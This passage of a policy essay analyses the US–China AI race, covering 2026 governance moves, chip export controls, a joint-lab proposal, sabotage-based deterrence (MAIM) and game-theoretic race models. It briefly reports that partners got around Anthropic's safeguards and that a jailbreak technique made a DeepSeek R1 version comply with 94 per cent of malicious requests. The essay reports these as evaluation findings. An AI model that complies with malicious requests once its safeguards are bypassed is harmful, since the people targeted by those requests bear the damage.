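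Policy on frontier risks has gone beyond the 2025 plan. In June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful models, after the company's partners found ways around the safeguards. An executive order now asks developers to let the government preview powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finished a voluntary framework for evaluating models by their 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that they will not disclose its contents or who has seen it. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, conclude that the White House has departed from the plan in its response to security problems.

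These steps are some evidence against the simplest form of the racing argument, because Washington added safety checks while Chinese models were drawing closer. But the checks are mostly voluntary. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president stressed that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

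The American plan is still in force. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, presents it as the national strategy, alongside later executive orders. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered that the term "Super Intelligence" replace "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). This could complicate drafting an agreement to halt superintelligence, because the American government now uses nearly the same word for AI in general.

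### What Beijing has done since

China turned Li's proposal into a treaty within a year. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the Asian signatories.

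China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that the organisation had 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The United States is not among the members named in these reports.

The agreement commits WAICO to promoting AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In November, however, the spokesman described its focus as practical cooperation with developing countries and building their skills. President Xi had already promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports. None of these measures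 would restrict what any laboratory may build.

The organisation also conflicts with the 2025 plan, which called the UN the main channel, because it operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. Beijing can present WAICO as a supplement to the UN, since UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and the agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter. But China founded WAICO and will host it in Shanghai, which gives it more influence over WAICO than over the UN.

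The 2026 conference also produced the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan and the International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026). On 17 July, China's main economic planning agency and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China to step up global cooperation on AI*, 2026). The 2025 plan already included these three areas, so the new plan looks more like a continuation than a replacement.

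### Which forum could agree a limit?

Neither government's plan makes bilateral talks its preferred forum. China prefers bodies open to all countries, while the United States prefers coalitions of countries that share its aims. The White House wants to agree new export controls within such coalitions so that it does not have to rely solely on multilateral treaty bodies. Before either plan appeared, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) listed disagreement about the UN's role among the obstacles to cooperation. Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* treats the struggle over international bodies as the central issue in the two countries' AI diplomacy.

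A limit on frontier models is more practical with two parties than with 38 or 193. Nearly all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so an agreement between the two governments would cover most of the relevant developers, and each government would have only one partner to monitor. Neither WAICO without the United States nor Pax Silica without China can provide that coverage.

A limit agreed only between the United States and China would eventually need wider support, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and companies can rent chips in third countries. Governments that had no part in writing it might also see it as an attempt by two powers to keep the technology for themselves, which is close to Li's complaint about a monopoly. The two governments could settle the terms first and then invite others to join, but Washington would have to accept a wider forum in which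 China has influence, and Beijing would have to accept that the main bargain would be made outside the UN.

### Rivalry or a shared agenda?

On one reading, both plans treat AI as a contest for influence, so near-parity makes the rivalry worse. A country with much weaker models has little to offer other countries. Once its models are almost as good, and cheap or free to download, governments in Asia, Africa and Latin America can choose between suppliers, and each sale or partnership is worth more to both the United States and China.

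The American text openly supports this reading. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* observes that the White House treats even its partners largely as customers or as obstacles it must bring into line. For China, the evidence comes more from Li's speech and WAICO than from the plan itself.

But the plans are weak evidence that near-parity caused the rivalry. The White House set dominance as its goal in 2025 while stating that America led in models, chips and data centres, and it might have set the same goal with a three-year lead. Competition for customers also differs from the race that worries people most, because a company trying to win contracts in Indonesia or Brazil may rush its tests but may also advertise its safety record.

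A more hopeful reading is that the plans overlap on testing, biosecurity and misuse, which would give two near-equals something to negotiate about. The texts bear out only part of this:

| Topic | In the American plan | In the Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for risks | Yes, including tests of Chinese models | Yes, with mutual recognition of assessments |
| Incident response | Yes, within the United States | Yes, with information shared between countries |
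| Interpretability research | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse | Yes, with specific weapons and cyberattacks | In general terms only |
| Biosecurity | Yes, with allies and partners | No |

Both plans call for testing, but for different purposes. American officials test Chinese models partly to warn buyers away from them, whereas China wants countries to recognise one another's assessments, which would make its models easier to sell. Exchanging testing methods would also be difficult while the White House keeps its evaluation framework secret. The United States could still propose biosecurity as a topic for the talks, but Beijing has not accepted it as common ground in its plan.

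Near-parity does make the remaining overlap more valuable. When Chinese models were years behind, American officials could learn most of what they needed by testing American ones. Now a Chinese developer can release a model with dangerous skills only months after an American developer does, so Washington has more reason to care how well Chinese laboratories test their models before release. Beijing has the same interest in American models, which are still more capable.

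The two plans could therefore support confidence-building measures, such as the incident channel of September 2026. Both governments could adopt such measures without giving up their positions on the UN or on American leadership.

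## Safety without a treaty: holding a lead, or threatening sabotage

The joint-limit argument assumes that a country with a narrow lead cannot make itself safe on its own. Two proposals challenge this, and neither requires a treaty, at least to begin with. Under the first, the United States would use chip controls to widen its lead, then give up part of that lead to work on safety. Under the second, each country would threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects to deter it from seeking dominance.

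### Spending a lead on safety

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He predicted that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems. If not, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one.

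Amodei did not think R1 weakened this case. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion, and smugglers can hide trade on that scale. Millions of chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and smuggling that many would be much harder to hide.

Amodei explained in an interview with ChinaTalk how a lead could help with safety. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate the United States, which he called "a very bad dilemma where there are no options".

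He also explained that he prefers chip controls to a faster American programme as a way to stay ahead, because holding a rival back creates time for care that speeding up would take away.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his essay on superintelligence. The chapter describes a period in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. Developers might then need to stop for six months to check that they could control their systems, or move much of their compute from capabilities to safety research. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would allow this, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

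Near-parity limits how long the leading country can pause without losing its lead. A country whose rival would need 24 months to catch up could pause for six and keep a reserve of 18. After Kimi K3's launch, the catch-up time was estimated at five to eight months or more, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of that time. A pause of one or two months would still be possible.

How much developers could improve safety in a month or two depends on what is wrong. They might fix a known fault in a model's safeguards in that time, but they could not count on solving an open research problem.

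### Could the United States widen its lead, and would it spend it?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips abroad and the distillation of American models. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate that access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

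Brundage and Werner doubt that a compute advantage can keep China far behind for long. A tenfold increase in compute improves performance much less than tenfold, and shortages have pushed Chinese researchers to use their chips more efficiently. Anthropic replies that finding more efficient methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. On this view, a country with more chips should find more of these methods.

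Kimi K3 seems to support Brundage and Werner's view, since Moonshot came close to the frontier with far less compute than its American rivals. But Anthropic attributes the narrow gap partly to smuggled chips, overseas data centres and distillation. Both explanations fit the results so far. The best test would be what Chinese developers achieve after the United States closes those routes.

Even a wide lead would make AI safer only if Americans chose to use the extra time for safety. American companies also race each other, as the cluster of major releases in November 2026 showed. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei responds that one law can bind all American companies, while no authority can bind both the United States and China. He accepts the common objection that a law slowing American companies would let China get ahead, and sees chip controls as the way to slow them without losing the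 lead.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that the law might require independent testers to examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the risks were unacceptable. Washington's voluntary framework does not go that far.

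The evidence that a close race makes developers less careful is also limited. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This is good evidence that Chinese safeguards were weaker, but it does not show that the narrow gap was the cause, and American developers kept their safeguards under the same competitive pressure.

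Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from tighter controls. Its argument may still be right, but this is a reason to give more weight to evidence from elsewhere. Amodei's position has been stable as the gap has narrowed. His early 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, again recommends chip controls, along with safety research and transparency rules, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

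### Offering China a deal from a position of strength

Aschenbrenner does not rule out an agreement with China, but he thinks it would have to come late. In a tight race, each side would fear a breakout, because a few months' head start on superintelligence might be decisive. He compares this with nuclear disarmament. A country that secretly builds a few more warheads gains little when both sides have thousands, but a secret programme could give it overwhelming power if both had none.

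He would therefore wait until the United States was clearly going to win. Washington would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Situational Awareness models this on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology and American military power backed the rules.

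The main difficulty is that China could not enforce the American promise. Aschenbrenner himself expects superintelligence to be powerful enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. A Chinese leader who believed him would have to trust the United States to keep its word after it no longer needed to.

The offer is also hard to time. If Washington makes it early, China may still expect to catch up. Waiting until victory is certain means going through a period when China can see defeat coming and still has time to attack. Aschenbrenner recognises this danger and presents the deal partly as a way to avoid last-minute sabotage. The offer is not available at near-parity, because the United States cannot show that it is going to win.

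Amodei's later proposal would start sooner and grow gradually. Democracies would share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries, to make joining steadily more attractive. Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression, so China could not join without changing how it governs. Aschenbrenner's deal would let the Communist Party govern its own territory without interference, which Beijing would presumably find easier to accept.

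Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* accepts much of Aschenbrenner's analysis of the technology but not his strategy. It argues that cooperating with China would serve American interests better, partly because very advanced AI may be uncontrollable, whichever country builds it.

### Are chips something to trade?

A government can use chips for leverage only if it is willing to supply more of them in exchange for something. American policy on this has been inconsistent. President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 processors to Chinese customers in late 2025, a few months after his administration promised in its AI Action Plan to deny adversaries computing power. The US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump* (2026). In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, Amodei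 compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The United States thus traded some of its leverage for money. It could instead have made the licences conditional on a Chinese commitment about AI risk, such as sharing safety test results.

Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which raises doubts about how much permission to buy them was worth to Beijing. Beijing may want to protect Huawei's market, or Chinese companies may have other ways to get what they need. It is unlikely that they held back because Chinese chips are better. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, a speaker noted that Huawei's published plans showed its next chip performing worse than its current one, and doubted that China could make anything dramatically better than the H200 within a decade.

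There is good evidence of other ways around American chip controls. Anthropic cites a case in which American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. It also cites reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. American law at the time covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

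A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the second route. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to this computing power.

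That estimate is a rough measure of what the access is worth. If Moonshot put out a major release every twelve months instead of every six, its newest model would be up to six months older when it was replaced. The effect on China's overall lag could be smaller, because other Chinese developers might release models in between. Moonshot also has a reason to stress the harm if it hopes to change the policy.

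Remote access to chips is a better bargaining tool than chip sales, because the United States can revoke it. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that a government can cut off rented computing power at once, whereas a country that has bought chips can use them to train one model after another. Selling chip-making equipment is the riskiest option, because the buyer can make more chips with it. Washington could offer licences for remote access in exchange for a Chinese commitment and withdraw them if China broke it, though China would keep any models it had already trained.

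Such an offer would work only if Beijing believed that good behaviour would lead the United States to ease the controls. The American advocates of controls give it little reason to believe this. McGuire and Anthropic both want controls to extend the American lead, and Amodei says the result could be a "commanding and long-lasting lead". He adds that he wants to stop China from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits. A Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that the United States would keep the controls whatever China agreed to.

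Brundage and Werner warn that if the Communist Party came to see American AI as a threat to its rule, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or build enormous data centres faster than the United States could. They recommend that Washington keep competing but reassure Beijing that it does not intend to use AI to undermine the Party.

Chinese statements about the controls conflict. Anthropic says that it is mainly officials and state media in China who call the controls futile, while executives at Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as a serious constraint. One executive said that the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". China's 2025 action plan also asks countries to remove technology barriers, which suggests that the barriers have some effect. The executives know their companies' needs better, so easing the controls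 is probably something valuable that Washington could offer.

It is less clear that Beijing would offer restraint on AI in exchange for it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials who had tried to discuss AI safety with China found little interest. He was not part of those talks, so his account is second-hand. But the talks took place when most observers thought the American lead was longer, and the chip controls were already in force. Bessent, who claimed in 2026 that the American lead made talks possible, would therefore need to explain why a longer lead had not done so earlier.

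### Calling off the race

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's success. They doubted that China had caught up, but argued that if it had, both countries should race less.

They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner receives $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, may sensibly run. If both start at the same line and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

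A simple calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that winning is better than cancelling by an amount W, losing is worse by an amount L, and a country has a probability p of winning. Racing is then worth pW − (1 − p)L compared with cancelling, so it is the better choice only if

p > L / (W + L)

If losing would be three times as bad as winning would be good, a country should race only if its chance of winning is above 75 per cent. A country with a wide lead might meet that condition, but two nearly equal countries, each with about a 50 per cent chance, would not.

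This is a good argument that near-parity makes an agreement more valuable, but it is less useful for judging whether the two countries could reach one. If the United States stopped and China secretly continued, the United States would probably lose, so it would need some way to know that China had stopped too. Amodei agrees that an even race is very dangerous, but he does not expect the two countries to call it off, so he tries to make it less even.

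Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that the AI race has no finishing line and that a bigger lead may bring a bigger reward. A country whose AI was 5 per cent better might gain an extra 5 per cent of world output, while one 10 per cent better might gain an extra 20 per cent. The second five points of advantage would then be worth three times as much as the first, so near-equals would gain the least from each extra effort, especially if the other side could match it.

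Aschenbrenner's picture would reverse this conclusion, because in it even a few months' lead could be decisive once AI systems were doing the research. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, the temptation to race is strongest near parity. The disagreement is about how quickly rewards grow with a small lead, and there is no direct evidence on this for systems much more capable than today's.

### A joint American–Chinese laboratory

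In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose a way for both countries to stop racing without giving up AI. They think disarmament would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on something more useful, while one that gives up frontier models also gives up the new medicines, scientific advances and economic growth those models could bring.

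AI models have a different advantage because one country can share a copy with another at almost no cost to itself. If each country always shared its best model with the other, neither could get ahead. But either one might share an inferior model and keep a better one secret.

Goldstein and Salib propose that the two countries build the best model together. A leading laboratory from each side, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, would merge into one that they jokingly call OpenSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, so that it could pay for the best researchers and the most compute. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the compute for running the models about equally, because a country that could run far fewer copies would benefit little from having an equal model.

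The last condition would be a very large concession for the United States. If it had 11 units of compute for every one in China, as in the estimate that Anthropic cites, an equal split would give each country six, so the United States would have to hand over five of its 11 units, or about 45 per cent. The laboratory would divide only the compute used for running models, so the actual transfer would be smaller, but the United States would still give up its clearest advantage.

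Near-parity makes the other half of the bargain, sharing the best American model, easier for the United States to accept. When Chinese models were years behind, sharing it would have given up a large lead. The American lead in models is now smaller, but Chinese companies also have less need for American help.

Amodei raises another objection to equal access in his earlier essay. Even if the two countries had equally good AI, he argues, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine them with a larger industrial base, so equal models would not preserve the balance of power. His critics could answer that the United States has military advantages too, but the objection shows that the two governments would have to agree on more than access to a model.

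The joint laboratory would also have to remain the best in the world, so no other developer in either country could be allowed to overtake it. Goldstein and Salib think governments could check this by watching only the largest projects, which need facilities that are easy to spot. But Washington would still have to hold back any American company about to build something better. In practice, the proposal limits everyone outside the laboratory and needs much of the monitoring that a verified limit requires.

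### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a different route, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, either country would expect the other to sabotage any attempt to dominate it through AI, much as the Cold War superpowers expected a nuclear attack to bring devastating nuclear retaliation.

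The argument's first premise is that a country with sole control of superintelligence could overpower every rival. Other countries would not trust its promise to behave well, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run or hacking a data centre, and bomb the data centre if that failed. A government that expected this response would have less reason to start the project.

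Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such attacks would be possible because frontier AI depends on huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that most AI companies have weak security and get their best chips through fragile supply chains. A developer could protect itself better, but this would take time and money away from AI research.

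MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack comes before the rival has done any harm. The attacker does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and it can deter others even if nobody can prove who carried out the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

Near-parity could make this arrangement more stable. A defender of MAIM, commenting on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argued that two countries would have less reason to attack if both were confident that the gap between them would stay small. The commenter made an exception for very fast AI self-improvement, which could turn a gap of a few months into a huge difference in capability.

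However, deterrence does not strictly require near-parity in models. A country with much weaker AI could still have skilled hackers and accurate missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to be especially tempted to go to war if they could neither disrupt the leader nor steal its models.

The two unilateral strategies therefore work against each other. Advocates of a wide lead want the United States to be so far ahead that China cannot catch up, but under MAIM that is when China would have most reason to attack. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that a country falling behind in an arms race may strike while it still can. A government planning to use a two-year lead for safety work would also have to plan to defend its data centres during that time.

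### When would a country attack?

Nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney ask when China should decide that the United States has gone too far, given that each step might be only slightly more alarming than the last.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest one trigger could be an "intelligence recursion", in which a large group of AI systems does AI research without human help. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested that limit by taking down the American power grid.

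The cyber example is only partly reassuring, because a country that attacks a power grid knows it is doing something hostile. AI companies, by contrast, already use their models to help with research and might move to fully automated research over months without intending to threaten anyone.

A rival would also have to notice the change. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that governments can count chips and data centres more easily than they can detect a better algorithm. DeepSeek R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

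Arnold describes two kinds of mistake that American intelligence could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was building superintelligence, leading the United States to attack. Or it might miss a new design that let China build superintelligence first. If both governments feared the second kind of mistake, each might attack early, and each would know the other was thinking the same way.

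China could probably watch the United States more easily than the United States could watch China, because American laboratories have poor security and work in an open society. Chinese companies also use foreign data centres, so if the United States wanted to bomb the computers training a Chinese model, it might have to bomb a country in South-East Asia.

Hendrycks and Khoja's case also depends on a rival having time to respond. One critic, David Abecassis, argued that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would be too fast. The two reply that most projections put the time at months or years, but these estimates are forecasts of something that has never happened.

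### Would the threat work?

An attack might fail or only delay the project. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers can rebuild a data centre, move a training run or spread it across several places, some of them hidden. A country that doubts its attack would succeed cannot make a very convincing threat.

A state threatening sabotage also has to consider retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American dominance in AI rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that choice, the threat of sabotage would not deter them. Wildeford and Delaney add that Washington could strengthen its position by protecting its data centres and threatening massive retaliation.

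Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whose critique Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it. If the two losses are about equal, the country might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting itself, which would slow it down. Rivals could also start with small attacks, threaten larger ones, and target the riskiest methods to give developers a reason to choose safer ones. This answer is stronger if the aim is to change how a country builds AI rather than to stop it altogether.

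They also argue that many of the objections apply to any race to superintelligence, since poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments whether or not anyone had named those fears. That is a fair reason to try to manage the danger, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace. Deterrence would also do little about models that fall short of superintelligence but could still help a terrorist.

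MAIM's supporters do not expect threats alone to be enough. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, agree on steps short of war, and place data centres away from cities. The United States and China could begin with a confidence-building measure such as the incident channel. For a more stable arrangement, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend verification and enforcement, including checks on chip locations and inspections of data centres. The two governments would then have to negotiate many of the inspections that a verified limit would need.

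## A model of the race: what a smaller gap does to safety

The racing argument depends on the claim that having a close rival leads a country to take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned that claim into a simple model more than a decade before Chinese AI systems came close to American ones. For two rivals who know each other's strength, the model gives a short formula.

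### The rules of the race

Two teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If the rival builds a safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and lies between 0 and 1. If e is 0.4, losing to a safe rival is 40 per cent as bad for a team as a disaster. Enmity in this sense falls when governments mind losing less or come to see a disaster as worse.

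The gap, Δ, is the difference between the two countries' capabilities. Capability and safety share the same units, so Δ measures the lead relative to how much full precautions would slow a country down. If full precautions would delay a country by ten months, a gap of 0.2 is a two-month lead.

### Why the leader's safety depends on the gap

Suppose both teams know the gap. The leader would like to be completely safe, but a very careful leader can be overtaken. If it chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. The follower's AI would then be safe with a probability of about s − Δ, so winning is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore accepts second place as long as

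s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level that satisfies this condition, s = Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap is at least as large as e. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives it again as a special case of a broader model and adds the follower's choice, Δ/e − Δ. This choice makes the follower's score equal to the leader's, so the leader would lose the race if it were any more careful.

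With e = 0.4, a gap of 0.2 gives the leader a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.05, safety falls to 0.125 and the risk rises to 87.5 per cent. With a gap of 0.4 or more, the leader takes full precautions without any agreement.

In the same formula, the leader's level of safety depends on how long precautions would delay it. With e = 0.4, a leader chooses complete safety if its lead is at least 40 per cent of the delay that full precautions would cause. A six-month lead, like the one CAISI estimated over GLM-5.2, would be enough if that delay were 15 months. If it were 30 months, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.5. Nobody has measured e or the delay, so these figures are only illustrative. But if the Carnegie Endowment is right that precautions need not slow progress, even near-equals can be safe without negotiating.

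### What an agreement would be worth

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way out of a dangerous race but do not analyse them, although their payoffs are enough to do so. If both teams promise complete safety and keep their word, the leader still wins and gets 1, while the follower gets 0.6. If only the leader keeps its word, the follower can win with a safety level just below 1 − Δ. At a gap of 0.2, the follower would get 0.8 by cheating, 0.6 under the agreement and 0.3 in an open race.

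| Gap | Leader's safety in a race | Risk of disaster | Follower's gain from agreeing | Follower's further gain from cheating undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 87.5% | 0.525 | 0.35 |

Near-parity makes an agreement more valuable to both sides, but it also makes the side that is behind more tempted to break it. In the model, the leader has no reason to cheat because it wins anyway. In reality, two near-equals might not know which of them was ahead, and then both could be tempted.

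As the gap narrows, the follower's gains from agreeing and from cheating rise in proportion. At any gap, cheating adds e/(1 − e) times as much as agreeing does, or two-thirds as much when e is 0.4. If a cheater who is caught in time returns to the open race, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below e, or 40 per cent in this example, whatever the gap. In this model, a narrower gap therefore makes an agreement more valuable without requiring inspectors to catch a larger share of cheats. The model leaves out how quickly inspectors must catch them, and Gan finds that countries have less time to respond to a secret advance when they are more alike.

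Enmity, by contrast, affects both safety and the detection that an agreement needs. Halving e improves the leader's safety as much as doubling the gap would, and it also halves the required chance of detection. This is a problem for using chip controls to widen the American lead. If the controls doubled the gap but also doubled enmity, the leader would be no safer than before, and an agreement would need stricter inspection.

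### Luck and the value of a small lead

In the original model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, which Emery-Xu and colleagues represent with a number, m, that they call decisiveness. The weaker country has a good chance of winning when m is low and almost none when m is very high.

Their payoffs give a simple answer for two exactly equal countries. A small cut in safety raises a country's chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which matters half the time because each country wins half the time. The two effects balance when

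e × s × m/4 = 1/2, or s = 2/(e × m)

With e = 0.4 and m = 40, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 98 per cent chance of winning, and both countries choose a safety level of only 0.125. With m = 10, the same advantage gives a 73 per cent chance, and they choose 0.5. With m = 5, it gives a 62 per cent chance, and they take full precautions even though neither has a lead.

Near-parity is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this to be unlikely early in a technology's development and to become more likely as researchers learn what works. For example, scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb could be built soon,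 and the United States greatly increased its spending.

The same may be true of AI. A government that thinks more chips reliably produce better models will consider the race more decisive than one that expects the next breakthrough to come from an unexpected idea.

### Knowing how strong the rival is

Governments often exchange information to build trust, but in these models it can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, and both know both. They draw each capability at random from a range. A wider range means that capability matters more to the result, so cutting corners matters less. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

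| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.4, capabilities between 0 and 0.4 | 50% | 81% | 67% |
| e = 1, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safest when neither team can tell whether it is ahead or behind, because neither then knows how much it would gain by cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes risks, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. If each also knows the other's capability, the danger is greatest when the two are close.

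Emery-Xu and colleagues find that luck can reverse the comparison between the last two situations. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, openness about capabilities increases the risk when decisiveness is above about 6 and reduces it below that level. With openness, countries that are far apart can relax, but near-equals can see that a small sacrifice of safety could win the race.

The paper illustrates the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile production. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. Accurate information had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. The launch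 showed the Americans that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because both decisions also had other causes. Kimi K3's launch looks more like Sputnik, because it publicly showed that a rival was close. Exchanging capability measurements could therefore backfire if Washington and Beijing both thought a lead of a few weeks would be decisive. Sharing methods for making models safe would not reveal who was ahead.

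### Laggards who gamble

A follower in the original model must either cut corners on safety or lose. In practice, it could also wait until it understood the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives both countries this option. In each period, each country either deploys a dangerous technology or keeps learning about it. A country that reaches the third of three knowledge levels can deploy safely.

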